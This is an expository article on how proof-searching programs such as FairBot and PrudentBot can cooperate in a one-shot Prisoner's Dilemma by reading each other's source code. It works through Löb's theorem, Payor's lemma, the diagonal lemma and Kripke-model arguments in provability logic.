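# Modal fixed-point cooperation between programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma: Critch's theorem, Payor's lemma and belief-threshold agents

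## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other

Modal fixed-point cooperation is a way for computer programs to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when each program can read the others' source code. Each program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof of a certain sentence about what the players will do. Their actions depend on these same proof searches, so the definitions are circular. Provability logic, a branch of modal logic that studies the operator "it is provable that", can be used to work out what such programs do. In 2023 Andrew Critch used a lemma of James Payor to show, in six lines, that a whole group of them can cooperate. The subject is part of open-source game theory, which is what *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the study of games between players with readable source code.

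### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The payoffs below come from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), with player 1's payoff listed first in each pair.

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

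*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open their space than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own space closed while the other programmer opens theirs.

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better by one unit either way, so D strictly dominates C. The same holds for player 2, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only his own payoffs to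 reason this way, and nothing about whether the other is rational.

The comparison assumes that player 2's move stays fixed while player 1's varies. That is reasonable if the players cannot see each other, since player 2's move then cannot depend on how player 1 decides. The assumption fails if player 2 can inspect player 1's decision procedure before moving.

### Programs as players

Two designers each write a program. Each program receives the other's source code as text and returns C or D, and the designers collect the payoffs in the table. X(Y) denotes the action that program X returns when its opponent is Y. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, admit only sets of programs in which every program halts against every other. This rules out some natural ideas, such as two programs that each begin by running the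 other and so never finish.

The designers are now playing a game in which each chooses a program. Tennenholtz calls a Nash equilibrium of this game a *program equilibrium*. It is a pair of programs (X, Y) such that neither designer could earn more by replacing their own program while the other program stays the same.

One program equilibrium gives cooperation almost for free. It uses an agent that compares the opponent's text with its own:

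```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == source code of CliqueBot:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The idea predates the equilibrium concept. McAfee described such an agent in 1984 in terms of recursion theory, and Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) presented a self-recognising program written in BASIC.

When two copies of CliqueBot meet, the texts match and both programs cooperate, for 2 each. If one designer submits any other program, the other designer's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so the deviating designer gets at most 1. Neither designer gains by deviating, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Readable source code thus makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, as Duclaux and colleagues note, because no program can get more than 1 against a program that always defects. Tennenholtz also proved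 that program equilibria in any game can support every outcome, including outcomes of independently randomised play, that gives each player at least the amount to which the others could hold that player down. In the table above that amount is 1.

CliqueBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call such an agent *unexploitable*. In symbols, X is unexploitable if Y(X) = C for every program Y with X(Y) = C. An unexploitable agent never gets the payoff 0. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with a copy of itself, which cooperates back.

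Its weakness is the comparison of texts. Suppose the second designer adds a comment, a line that the computer skips when it runs the program:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent):
    # tidied up before submission
    if opponent == source code of CliqueBot:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The two programs follow the same rule, but their files differ by one line. Each program compares the other's file with its own, finds a mismatch and returns D. Both designers wanted mutual cooperation and wrote programs meant to achieve it, but they get 1 each. Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces are enough to cause this, and Critch observes that a C++ version and a Python version will always defect against each other.

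A designer could give the program a list of acceptable texts, but would then have to foresee every acceptable opponent. The program could compare behaviour instead of text, but van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) object in *Program equilibrium* that no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. However, it is enough for the program to establish that its opponent will cooperate in this match, which is a narrower question than whether the two programs are fully equivalent.

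### FairBot and the apparent regress

FairBot, the agent that Barasz and colleagues built on this idea, cooperates exactly when it is provable that its opponent cooperates with it. Here it is beside the two simplest agents, which ignore their input:

```
def CooperateBot(opponent):
    return C

def DefectBot(opponent):
    return D

def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C":
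        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PA is Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. We can use PA to reason about programs because a program is a string of symbols, which can be coded as a number, and running the program then amounts to a calculation on numbers.

Proofs are also strings, and checking one is mechanical, so FairBot could in principle test every string in turn. If no proof exists, an unlimited search never ends. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this problem in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* by letting the agents consult an oracle, an idealised device that correctly determines whether a given sentence is provable. A program that actually runs needs a limit on proof length instead, but the logic is easier to follow without one.

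CooperateBot's code has one instruction, and PA easily proves that it returns C, so FairBot cooperates and both get 2. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault, since FairBot could have had 3 by defecting. If PA does not prove falsehoods, there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects and both get 1.

The match between two FairBots is harder to analyze. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". The first cooperates if there is a proof of B. But the second cooperates only if there is a proof of A, so a proof of B seems to require a proof that A is provable, which seems to require a proof that B is provable, and so on. No finite proof could contain this endless chain. Neither program cooperates without a proof, so apparently both searches must fail and both programs must defect.

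Most people find this convincing. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty about a FairBot-like agent with a limit on proof length, around 95% guessed that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the program would defect. A more careful guesser might say that the question has no determinate answer. The two definitions are consistent with both proofs existing and both programs cooperating, and they also seem consistent with neither proof existing and both programs defecting.

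It follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about sentences implied by their own provability, that two FairBots cooperate with each other. The explanation depends on exactly what PA can prove about its own proofs.

### What the box means

A fixed scheme assigns every string of symbols a code number, called its Gödel number. A calculation can then check whether the number n codes a correct PA proof of the sentence x, and PA can express this condition. So there is a sentence of arithmetic, written □x, which means that some number codes a PA proof of x.

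The notation ⊢x also has to do with the provability of x, and the two are easy to confuse. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, separates them by where the speaker stands. ⊢x is a remark that a mathematician makes about PA from outside: a proof of x exists. □x is a sentence in the language of PA, which can occur as a part of longer sentences and as a line in a proof. FairBot's definition needs the second kind of expression. If A is the sentence that FairBot cooperates and B the sentence that its opponent cooperates, then anyone who reads FairBot's code can derive

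⊢ A ↔ □B.

The whole line is a claim about PA. The □B inside it belongs to what PA proves.

Three rules, called the Löb conditions, govern the box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb arrived at them by simplifying conditions that Hilbert and Bernays had used in 1939.

*Necessitation* is the rule that if ⊢x, then ⊢□x. It holds because any proof of x has some code number n, and PA can prove by calculation that n codes a proof of x. In the match against CooperateBot, PA proves B from the code, so ⊢□B. Since ⊢ A ↔ □B, we get ⊢A, which means that FairBot provably cooperates. The rule covers only sentences that PA has proved. It does not give x → □x, since a sentence may be true without having a proof.

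*Distributivity* is the principle ⊢ □(x → y) → (□x → □y). Given a proof of x → y and a proof of x, one can prove y by joining the two proofs and adding y as the last line. For example, if there is a proof that B cooperates whenever A does, and a proof that A cooperates, then there is a proof that B cooperates.

*Internal necessitation* is the principle ⊢ □x → □□x, which says that whatever is provable is provably provable. Proving it means carrying out the argument for necessitation inside PA, which is laborious. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimate that the full verification takes about a dozen pages. With two FairBots, if A has a proof, then PA can prove that A has one, and since B is provably equivalent to □A, PA can then prove B. In symbols, □A → □□A → □B. So PA proves that if one FairBot's cooperation is provable, the other's is too, though this doesn't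 yet show whether either is provable.

### How a program can mention its own code

FairBot's code contains the name "FairBot" in the sentence whose proof it searches for. This name cannot stand for a complete copy of the code written out in place, because the code would then have to be longer than itself.

Tennenholtz deals with the matter by recalling a point of John von Neumann's: a program is a list of instructions, and it is also a file that programs can read. The computer that runs the match can simply hand each program its own file. Even without such help a program can construct its own text, a technique that Barasz and colleagues informally call quining. The corresponding result in logic is the diagonal lemma. For any formula F(n) with one gap for a number, there is a sentence ψ such that

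⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝),

where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code number of ψ. The sentence ψ is thus provably equivalent to the claim that ψ itself has the property F. Critch gives a proof for a more general version, and with a single gap it goes like this.

1. Take any formula θ(n) with one gap, and put the code number of θ into θ's own gap. The result is the sentence θ(⌜θ⌝). Let e be the function that takes the code number of θ to the code number of this sentence. It is a plain operation on text, and PA can express it.
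2. Let β(n) be the formula F(e(n)).
3. Let ψ be the sentence β(⌜β⌝). By step 2, ψ amounts to F(e(⌜β⌝)). By step 1, e(⌜β⌝) is the code number of β(⌜β⌝), and that sentence is ψ.

The sentence ψ contains instructions for computing its own code number rather than a copy of itself. The same construction, with a second free variable for the opponent's code, produces FairBot.

This also means that FairBot's definition is not viciously circular. The program's text is complete before it runs, and when it runs, it searches for proofs about that text without calling itself and waiting for the answer. The regress between two FairBots raises doubt about whether the proof exists, but FairBot is well defined either way.

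### Soundness, consistency and Gödel's second theorem

Let ⊥ stand for a plainly false sentence, such as 0 = 1. A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove ⊥. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a theory is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence it does not prove. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. For the agents discussed here, we need soundness only for sentences about what they do.

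If PA is sound, FairBot cannot be exploited. It returns C only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and by soundness the opponent then does cooperate. So FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, whatever the opponent's code.

Could PA itself prove that it is at least consistent? In box notation the claim of consistency is ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of ⊥". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, in the form needed here, is that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove ¬□⊥. The proof in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses nothing beyond the diagonal lemma and the three rules. The lemma supplies a sentence G with ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. Then:

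1. ⊢ G → (□G → ⊥), which is one half of the equivalence, rewritten.
2. ⊢ □G → (□□G → □⊥), from line 1 by necessitation and two uses of distributivity.
3. ⊢ □G → □□G, by internal necessitation.
4. ⊢ □G → □⊥, from lines 2 and 3.

The contrapositive of line 4 is ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. Suppose that ⊢ ¬□⊥. Then ⊢ ¬□G, so ⊢ G by the choice of G. Necessitation gives ⊢ □G, which contradicts ⊢ ¬□G. A theory that proves its own consistency is therefore inconsistent.

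The theorem shows why consistency alone is too weak an assumption to guarantee FairBot's safety. If PA is consistent, it remains consistent when the false sentence □⊥ is added as an axiom, because PA cannot refute □⊥. But the enlarged theory is not sound. An opponent with the code "return C if PA proves 0 = 1, otherwise return D" always defects, but the enlarged theory proves that it cooperates. A FairBot that searched for proofs in that theory would therefore cooperate and get 0.

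The theorem also limits what PA can prove about ordinary matches. Suppose FairBot plays DefectBot, and let A stand for FairBot's cooperation and B for DefectBot's. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so B is provably equivalent to ⊥, and □B to □⊥. Since ⊢ A ↔ □B, we get ⊢ A ↔ □⊥. The sentence "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA, so it is true but PA cannot prove it. Adding ¬□⊥ to PA as an axiom gives a stronger theory that can prove it. Barasz and colleagues use that theory for an agent called PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

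## How Löb's theorem makes FairBots cooperate

Suppose that PA proves the sentence □x → x, "if x has a proof, then x". Anyone who trusts PA accepts this sentence for every x, so one might expect PA to prove it for every x. Löb's theorem is that PA proves it only in the cases where PA also proves x:

if ⊢ □x → x, then ⊢ x.

Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability (⊢ H ↔ □H) is provable. Löb proved three years later that it is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. One half of the equivalence is □H → H, so H is provable by Löb's theorem.

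When a FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, each cooperates if and only if the other's cooperation is provable. Since the two programs are the same, the sentences stating that they cooperate are also the same sentence, A. Hence ⊢ A ↔ □A, as with Henkin's sentence, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢ A.

### The proof

Assume that ⊢ □x → x. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then x".

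1. ⊢ L ↔ (□L → x), by the diagonal lemma. **The auxiliary sentence enters here.**
2. ⊢ □(L → (□L → x)), from one half of line 1 by necessitation.
3. ⊢ □L → □(□L → x), from line 2 by distributivity.
4. ⊢ □L → (□□L → □x), from line 3 by distributivity again.
5. ⊢ □L → □□L. **This is internal necessitation.**
6. ⊢ □L → □x, from lines 4 and 5.
7. ⊢ □L → x, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. ⊢ L, since line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
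9. ⊢ □L, from line 8 by necessitation.
10. ⊢ x, from lines 7 and 9.

Suppose L has a proof. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then x", and PA also proves that L is provable. Combining these proofs gives a proof of x, and by the assumption x is then true. So if L is provable, then x. That conditional is L itself, so we have proved L, and x follows.

The reasoning resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then x" seems to prove any x. Here the argument proves x only when the assumption holds, because line 7 uses the assumption to get from □x to x.

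Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which x is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is then another way of writing ¬□⊥, and L becomes a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability.

### Two FairBots with different code

Now suppose one FairBot is written in C++ and the other in Python. A and B are then different sentences of arithmetic, and the two programs give ⊢ A ↔ □B and ⊢ B ↔ □A. Barasz and colleagues apply Löb's theorem to the conjunction A ∧ B, the statement that both cooperate.

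1. ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B, which are one half of each definition.
2. ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of a conjunction yields a proof of each part.
4. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem with A ∧ B as x.

So PA proves B, the first FairBot's search succeeds, and it returns C. The second FairBot finds a proof of A in the same way. We don't need to assume that PA is sound, because a FairBot cooperates whenever the proof it searches for exists, and here it does. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved it in an unpublished draft.

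Line 4 is a conditional claim about what the programs would do if a proof of mutual cooperation existed, and PA can verify it from the code. Löb's theorem then turns this into an unconditional claim. PA therefore doesn't need to establish that A is provable before it can prove B, and the apparent regress came from assuming that it did.

Only the implications in line 1 matter to the derivation, so this kind of cooperation is much more robust than CliqueBot's. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in different theories, provided that both theories include PA, because a PA proof of B is then a proof in the first FairBot's theory too. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which one FairBot uses PA plus the consistency of PA and the other uses PA plus the *inconsistency* of PA. The two programs still cooperate, even though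 their theories contradict each other.

### Why mutual defection drops out

The two definitions alone do not favour cooperation. We can see this with a Kripke model, the standard device for testing modal formulas. It is a set of "worlds" with arrows between some of them. A sentence such as A is true or false at each world, and □A is true at a world if A is true at every world reached by an arrow from it.

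In a model with a single world and an arrow from that world to itself, □A has the same truth value as A, and □B the same as B, so both definitions reduce to A ↔ B. This holds whether both programs cooperate or both defect. Necessitation, distributivity and internal necessitation are all valid in this model, so these three rules cannot exclude mutual defection.

Löb's theorem fails in the one-world model. Because □A has the same truth value as A there, □A → A is true even when A is false. The theorem's proof uses an auxiliary sentence L with L ↔ (□L → x), but the model has no such sentence when x is false, because L would have to be true exactly when it is false. In PA the diagonal lemma guarantees that L exists, so the one-world model does not correctly describe provability in PA. The self-referential sentence L therefore rules out mutual defection, although it appears in neither program.

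The logic GL adds Löb's theorem, in the form □(□x → x) → □x, to the basic rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, the matching Kripke models meet two conditions. If one arrow leads from a first world to a second and another from the second to a third, then an arrow also leads directly from the first to the third, and no chain of arrows goes on forever. No world can therefore have an arrow to itself, because that would make an endless chain.

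This condition lets us work out the match starting from the ends of the chains. At a world with no outgoing arrows, □A and □B are true because there are no worlds to check, so A and B are true by their definitions. At a world whose arrows lead only to such end worlds, □A and □B are true because A and B are true at all the end worlds, so both programs cooperate here too. By repeating this step, we find that A and B are true at every world.

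Barasz and colleagues remark that the "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry between the outcomes. We can test this by having each program cooperate *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Then ¬A ↔ □¬B and ¬B ↔ □¬A, and the derivation above, with ¬A and ¬B in place of A and B, shows that both programs defect. By Löb's theorem, then, both programs take whichever action requires a proof, and FairBots cooperate because their designers made cooperation the action that requires one.

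### What FairBot needs from soundness and consistency

If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues point out for the version with limited proof length. If a designer replaced one FairBot with another program, that program could get more than 2 only by defecting while the remaining FairBot cooperates, and soundness rules this out.

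PA can prove that FairBot is safe against a given opponent only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates. The safety claim is A → B, which says that if FairBot cooperates, so does the opponent. Since ⊢ A ↔ □B, this is equivalent to □B → B, and by Löb's theorem, PA proves that sentence only if it proves B.

The safety claim is that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. FairBot defects only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. The need for a consistency assumption is easy to overlook. In the comments under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026), an essay on a relative of FairBot, its author admits to being surprised that the match against DefectBot required one.

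PA+1 is PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥, which is enough to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+2 is PA+1 with the further axiom ¬□□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA+1. Each theory in the series can prove some failures of proof search that the previous one cannot.

### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues place FairBot in a larger class of programs whose actions depend only on what is provable about their opponents' behaviour. Let [X(Z)] be the sentence "X cooperates with Z". Call a modal formula *fully modalized* if every variable in it stands inside a box. A program X is a *modal agent of rank k* if there are a fully modalized formula φ and modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank lower than k, such that for every program Z

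⊢ [X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)]).

The agents Y₁, …, Yₙ are third programs, and X's action can depend on how Z would act against them as well as on how Z acts against X. A rank-0 agent uses no third programs. FairBot has rank 0, and its formula is □p, where p stands for the opponent's cooperation. CooperateBot and DefectBot also have rank 0, with the constant formulas ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false). Each Yᵢ must have a lower rank than X, which prevents an endless chain of references from one agent to another.

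Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike whenever PA proves that they behave alike against everyone. CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a reformatted one, so it is not a modal agent.

When two modal agents meet, each definition mentions the other agent's action. Substituting one definition into the other leaves an equation for a single sentence. For two FairBots it is A ↔ □□A. The fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, covers all such equations. If every p in φ(p) stands inside a box, there is a formula ψ without p such that

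GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ),

and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For example, the equation p ↔ ¬□p has the solution ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA. Henkin's equation p ↔ □p has the solution ⊤. *A primer on provability logic* extends the theorem to several equations at once, and its uniqueness part to solutions that are sentences of arithmetic, such as statements about actual programs.

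The Kripke models show why there is only one solution. Since p occurs only inside boxes, the truth value of φ(p) at a world depends only on the worlds reachable from it by arrows. Every chain of arrows ends, so the values at the end worlds determine all the others.

Without the boxes, the equations can have more than one solution or none. For example, A ↔ B has two solutions, and A ↔ B together with B ↔ ¬A has none. Barasz and colleagues raise this problem for the earlier approach of van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, who looked for fixed points among strategies that respond directly to each other's outputs.

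Because the solution is unique, we can solve a match quickly by guessing an answer and checking that PA proves the equations for it. For two FairBots, if we guess that A and B are both ⊤, the definitions become ⊤ ↔ □⊤, which PA proves, so both programs cooperate. If we instead guess that both are ⊥, the definitions become ⊥ ↔ □⊥, and PA would have to prove ¬□⊥, which it cannot do if it is consistent. A person who finds mutual defection equally plausible is assuming that PA is consistent, but the proofs that the FairBots search for cannot use that assumption.

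The theorem can also be used to compute the outcome of a match without searching through proofs. The solution for a pair of modal agents is a formula built from ⊤, ⊥ and boxes, such as □⊥ for FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues evaluate these formulas assuming that PA, PA+1 and the rest of the series are consistent, so □⊥ counts as false and FairBot defects. Two of them wrote a program to do this calculation. Deciding whether GL proves a formula can be very slow in the worst case, but according to the primer the program was fast enough to check the examples in their paper.

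### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot when it could have had 3. PrudentBot avoids this by making a further check on its opponent:

```
def PrudentBot(opponent):
    if (PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C"
            and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

A proof in PA+1 is the same thing as a proof in PA that starts from the assumption ¬□⊥. In box notation, then, with P for PrudentBot,

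⊢ [P(X)] ↔ □[X(P)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[X(DefectBot)]).

PrudentBot has rank 1 because its definition refers to DefectBot. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable because it never cooperates without a PA proof that its opponent cooperates. Its four matches go as follows.

- Against DefectBot, the search for a proof of cooperation fails if PA is consistent, so PrudentBot defects.
- Against CooperateBot, PA proves that the opponent cooperates. But CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot too, so PA+1 cannot prove otherwise unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot defects and gets 3. The proof of this outcome needs PA+2.
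- Against FairBot, PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can verify that this proof exists, so the second condition drops out of the formula. What remains is [P(FairBot)] ↔ □[FairBot(P)], and FairBot's own definition is the mirror image. These are the equations for two FairBots, so both programs cooperate.
- Against another PrudentBot, PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The second condition again drops out, and both programs cooperate.

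PrudentBot needs the stronger theory for its second condition. If it used PA for both searches, it would need a PA proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Such a proof would establish PA's consistency, so the search would fail and PrudentBot would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against copies of itself. Any higher theory in the series would work in place of PA+1, and Barasz and colleagues point out that a higher theory would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe.

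Abram Demski argues in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, because the difference between PA and PA+1 can determine whether agents cooperate. Two FairBots are a counterexample, since they cooperate with either theory. But the criticism applies to PrudentBot, whose designer has to get the relation between the two theories right.

This table gives the outcomes, with the row program's action first. The last column gives the row program's total payoff from one match against each of the four programs.

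| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D | 4 |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | 6 |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 7 |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 8 |

PrudentBot's lead over FairBot comes entirely from defecting against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues argue that people feel they should reward an unconditional cooperator because they picture the opponent as a person. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, whatever the host does. The virus is therefore a CooperateBot in this game, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

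The totals also depend on which opponents are in the table. TrollBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with *DefectBot*, so CooperateBot does better against it than PrudentBot does. More generally, whenever two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, so no modal agent can be best against all opponents. Some modal agents cooperate only on the basis of proofs in theories far up the series. Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot, including PrudentBot, fails to reach mutual cooperation with some of these.

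PrudentBot has to consult a third program, because no rank-0 agent can both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

### Dissatisfaction with the proof

Two FairBots do cooperate, and Levine notes that proofs of this kind have now been machine-checked. The complaints are about the argument, and one concerns its use of the auxiliary sentence L. According to Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), a cooperation proof that starts by proving Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines of logic, while one that needs no such sentence takes about 6. The essay on Kripke frames objects that L has to be put in by hand. It aims to derive the consequences of the two programs' definitions mechanically, but with FairBots this worked only after L had been added to the premises.

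The other complaint is that a player could hardly use the argument to decide what to do. If you were the first FairBot, you would know that your opponent cooperates if your own cooperation is provable, so you would ask whether it is. The proof that it is uses L, which in this match is the sentence "if L is provable, then we both cooperate", but neither you nor your opponent was asking about L. The essay describes a hope for something closer to ordinary strategic thinking ("if I do this, he'll do that") and reports finding nothing of the kind in the proof for FairBots. Payor's lemma meets both complaints by changing the condition that the agents check.

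## Payor's lemma and how it differs from Löb's theorem

Let x be the sentence "both programs cooperate". Two FairBots satisfy □x → x, because a proof of x would make each of them cooperate, and Löb's theorem then gives x. Now suppose that each program searches for a proof of the conditional □x → x instead, and cooperates if it finds one. These programs satisfy

⊢ □(□x → x) → x.

The conditional inside the outer box means "if there is a proof that we both cooperate, then we both cooperate". So the programs don't need a proof of x. They need only a proof that a proof of x would be enough. Payor's lemma is that this weaker test also leads to cooperation. For any sentence x,

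if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

### The proof

Critch published the lemma in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* in February 2023 and credited it to James Payor. A month later, he explained the six-line proof in words in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*.

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). This is a tautology, of the form a → (b → a).
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
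3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, by chaining lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

Line 1 holds because a conditional is true whenever its second half is true. Line 2 follows because anyone who has a proof of x can extend it by a step to a proof of □x → x. So if x has a proof, the programs will find what they are searching for and both cooperate. This gives line 4, which is the conditional whose proof the programs search for. Since we have just proved it, their searches succeed.

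Payor originally assumed the two-way implication ⊢ □(□x → x) ↔ x. Critch noticed that the proof uses only one direction and rewrote the lemma to assume only that one. The two versions apply to the same sentences, because once we have proved x, line 5 gives the other side of the equivalence. But the one-way version is easier to use. Suppose one of the programs also cooperates with every opponent written in Python. Its code still shows that it cooperates if □(□x → x), which is all that the lemma requires of it, but does not show that it cooperates *only* if □(□x → x).

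### What the proof does without

The proof of Löb's theorem begins by using the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence L with L ↔ (□L → x). Payor's proof has no such step, and every line is about x. According to Critch, this is because x already has the structure that L supplies in Löb's proof. The programs search for proofs about x, and x is a sentence about what those programs do. The self-reference is in the programs' code, so the proof doesn't have to add any. A program still needs the diagonal lemma, or some equivalent trick, to refer to its own code. FairBots need it for that too, but the proof that they cooperate uses it a second time, to construct L.

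Payor's proof also does not use internal necessitation, the principle □x → □□x. It uses only necessitation, distributivity and ordinary propositional logic, which together make up K, the weakest of the standard modal logics. Kumar (2023) points out in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that the lemma therefore holds in every *normal* modal logic, meaning every logic that contains K and keeps its rules.

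The proof doesn't need full distributivity. Line 2 puts boxes around the two sides of an implication that we have already proved, which requires only a weaker rule: from ⊢ x → y, infer ⊢ □x → □y. Demski points this out in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) and calls the rule *weak distributivity*. Löb's proof needs full distributivity because one step goes from □(□L → x) to □□L → □x without a proof of □L → x. The difference matters if the box stands for a credence above some threshold, because credences can obey the weak rule without obeying the full one.

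In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that Löb's theorem itself could be proved without L, by building a whole proof that refers to itself. Payor's lemma does not settle that conjecture, because it reaches the same conclusion as Löb's theorem from a different hypothesis.

### Kripke models

The Kripke models that allowed mutual defection between FairBots also show how the two hypotheses differ. A world v is *visible* from a world u if an arrow leads from u to v. The worlds and arrows, without the truth values, form a *Kripke frame*. As before, □x is true at u if x is true at every world visible from u. ◇x is true at u if x is true at some world visible from u, so ◇x is the same as ¬□¬x, "x is not provably false".

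Different logics correspond to different restrictions on the arrows, and *Intuitionistic Gödel-Löb logic, à la Simpson* (2023) states the standard results. K proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every model. K4, which adds internal necessitation, proves exactly those true at every world of every model where visibility is transitive, meaning that any world visible from a visible world is itself visible. GL's frames are the transitive ones without endless chains of arrows.

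In the model with a single world that is visible from itself, we can erase the boxes, and the FairBots' definitions allow either outcome. For programs that cooperate exactly when □(□x → x), the definition becomes

x ↔ (x → x).

The right-hand side is true whatever x is, so x is true. The new definition therefore rules out mutual defection even in this model, where Löb's theorem fails.

### Two worlds deep

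The same method proves the lemma in general. Let H be the hypothesis □(□x → x) → x, and suppose H is true at every world of some model but x is false at a world u.

1. Since H is true at u and x is false there, □(□x → x) must be false at u. So from u there is a visible world v at which □x → x is false. That means □x is true at v and x is false at v.
2. H is true at v as well, and x is false there, so we can repeat the step. From v there is a visible world w at which x is false.
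3. But □x is true at v, so x is true at w. This is a contradiction, so x cannot be false at u.

The argument places no restriction on the arrows, so it works in every frame. It uses H only at u and at v, which is one arrow away from u. K therefore proves (H ∧ □H) → x, and the lemma follows because necessitation turns ⊢ H into ⊢ □H. A comment under *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) similarly points out that a two-player version of the argument doesn't need transitivity, although provability logic supplies it.

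Proving Löb's theorem in the same way requires GL's ban on endless chains. Suppose that □x → x is true at every world and x is false at u. Then □x is false at u, so x is false at some world v visible from u. The same reasoning applies at v, and repeating it gives an endless chain of worlds where x is false. No step produces a contradiction, but GL forbids the chain as a whole. This argument is a form of induction backwards along the arrows. If x is true at a world whenever it is true at all the worlds visible from it, then x is true everywhere.

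The other way to finish is to use L, whose definition forces a contradiction after finitely many steps. The March 2026 essay on Kripke frames compared the two routes for a pair of players. With FairBots and the sentence L, its author had to go four worlds deep to find a contradiction, but with the new test he needed only two. He preferred two because it matched his sense of how people reason about each other, where one player imagines the other, who imagines the first, and neither goes further.

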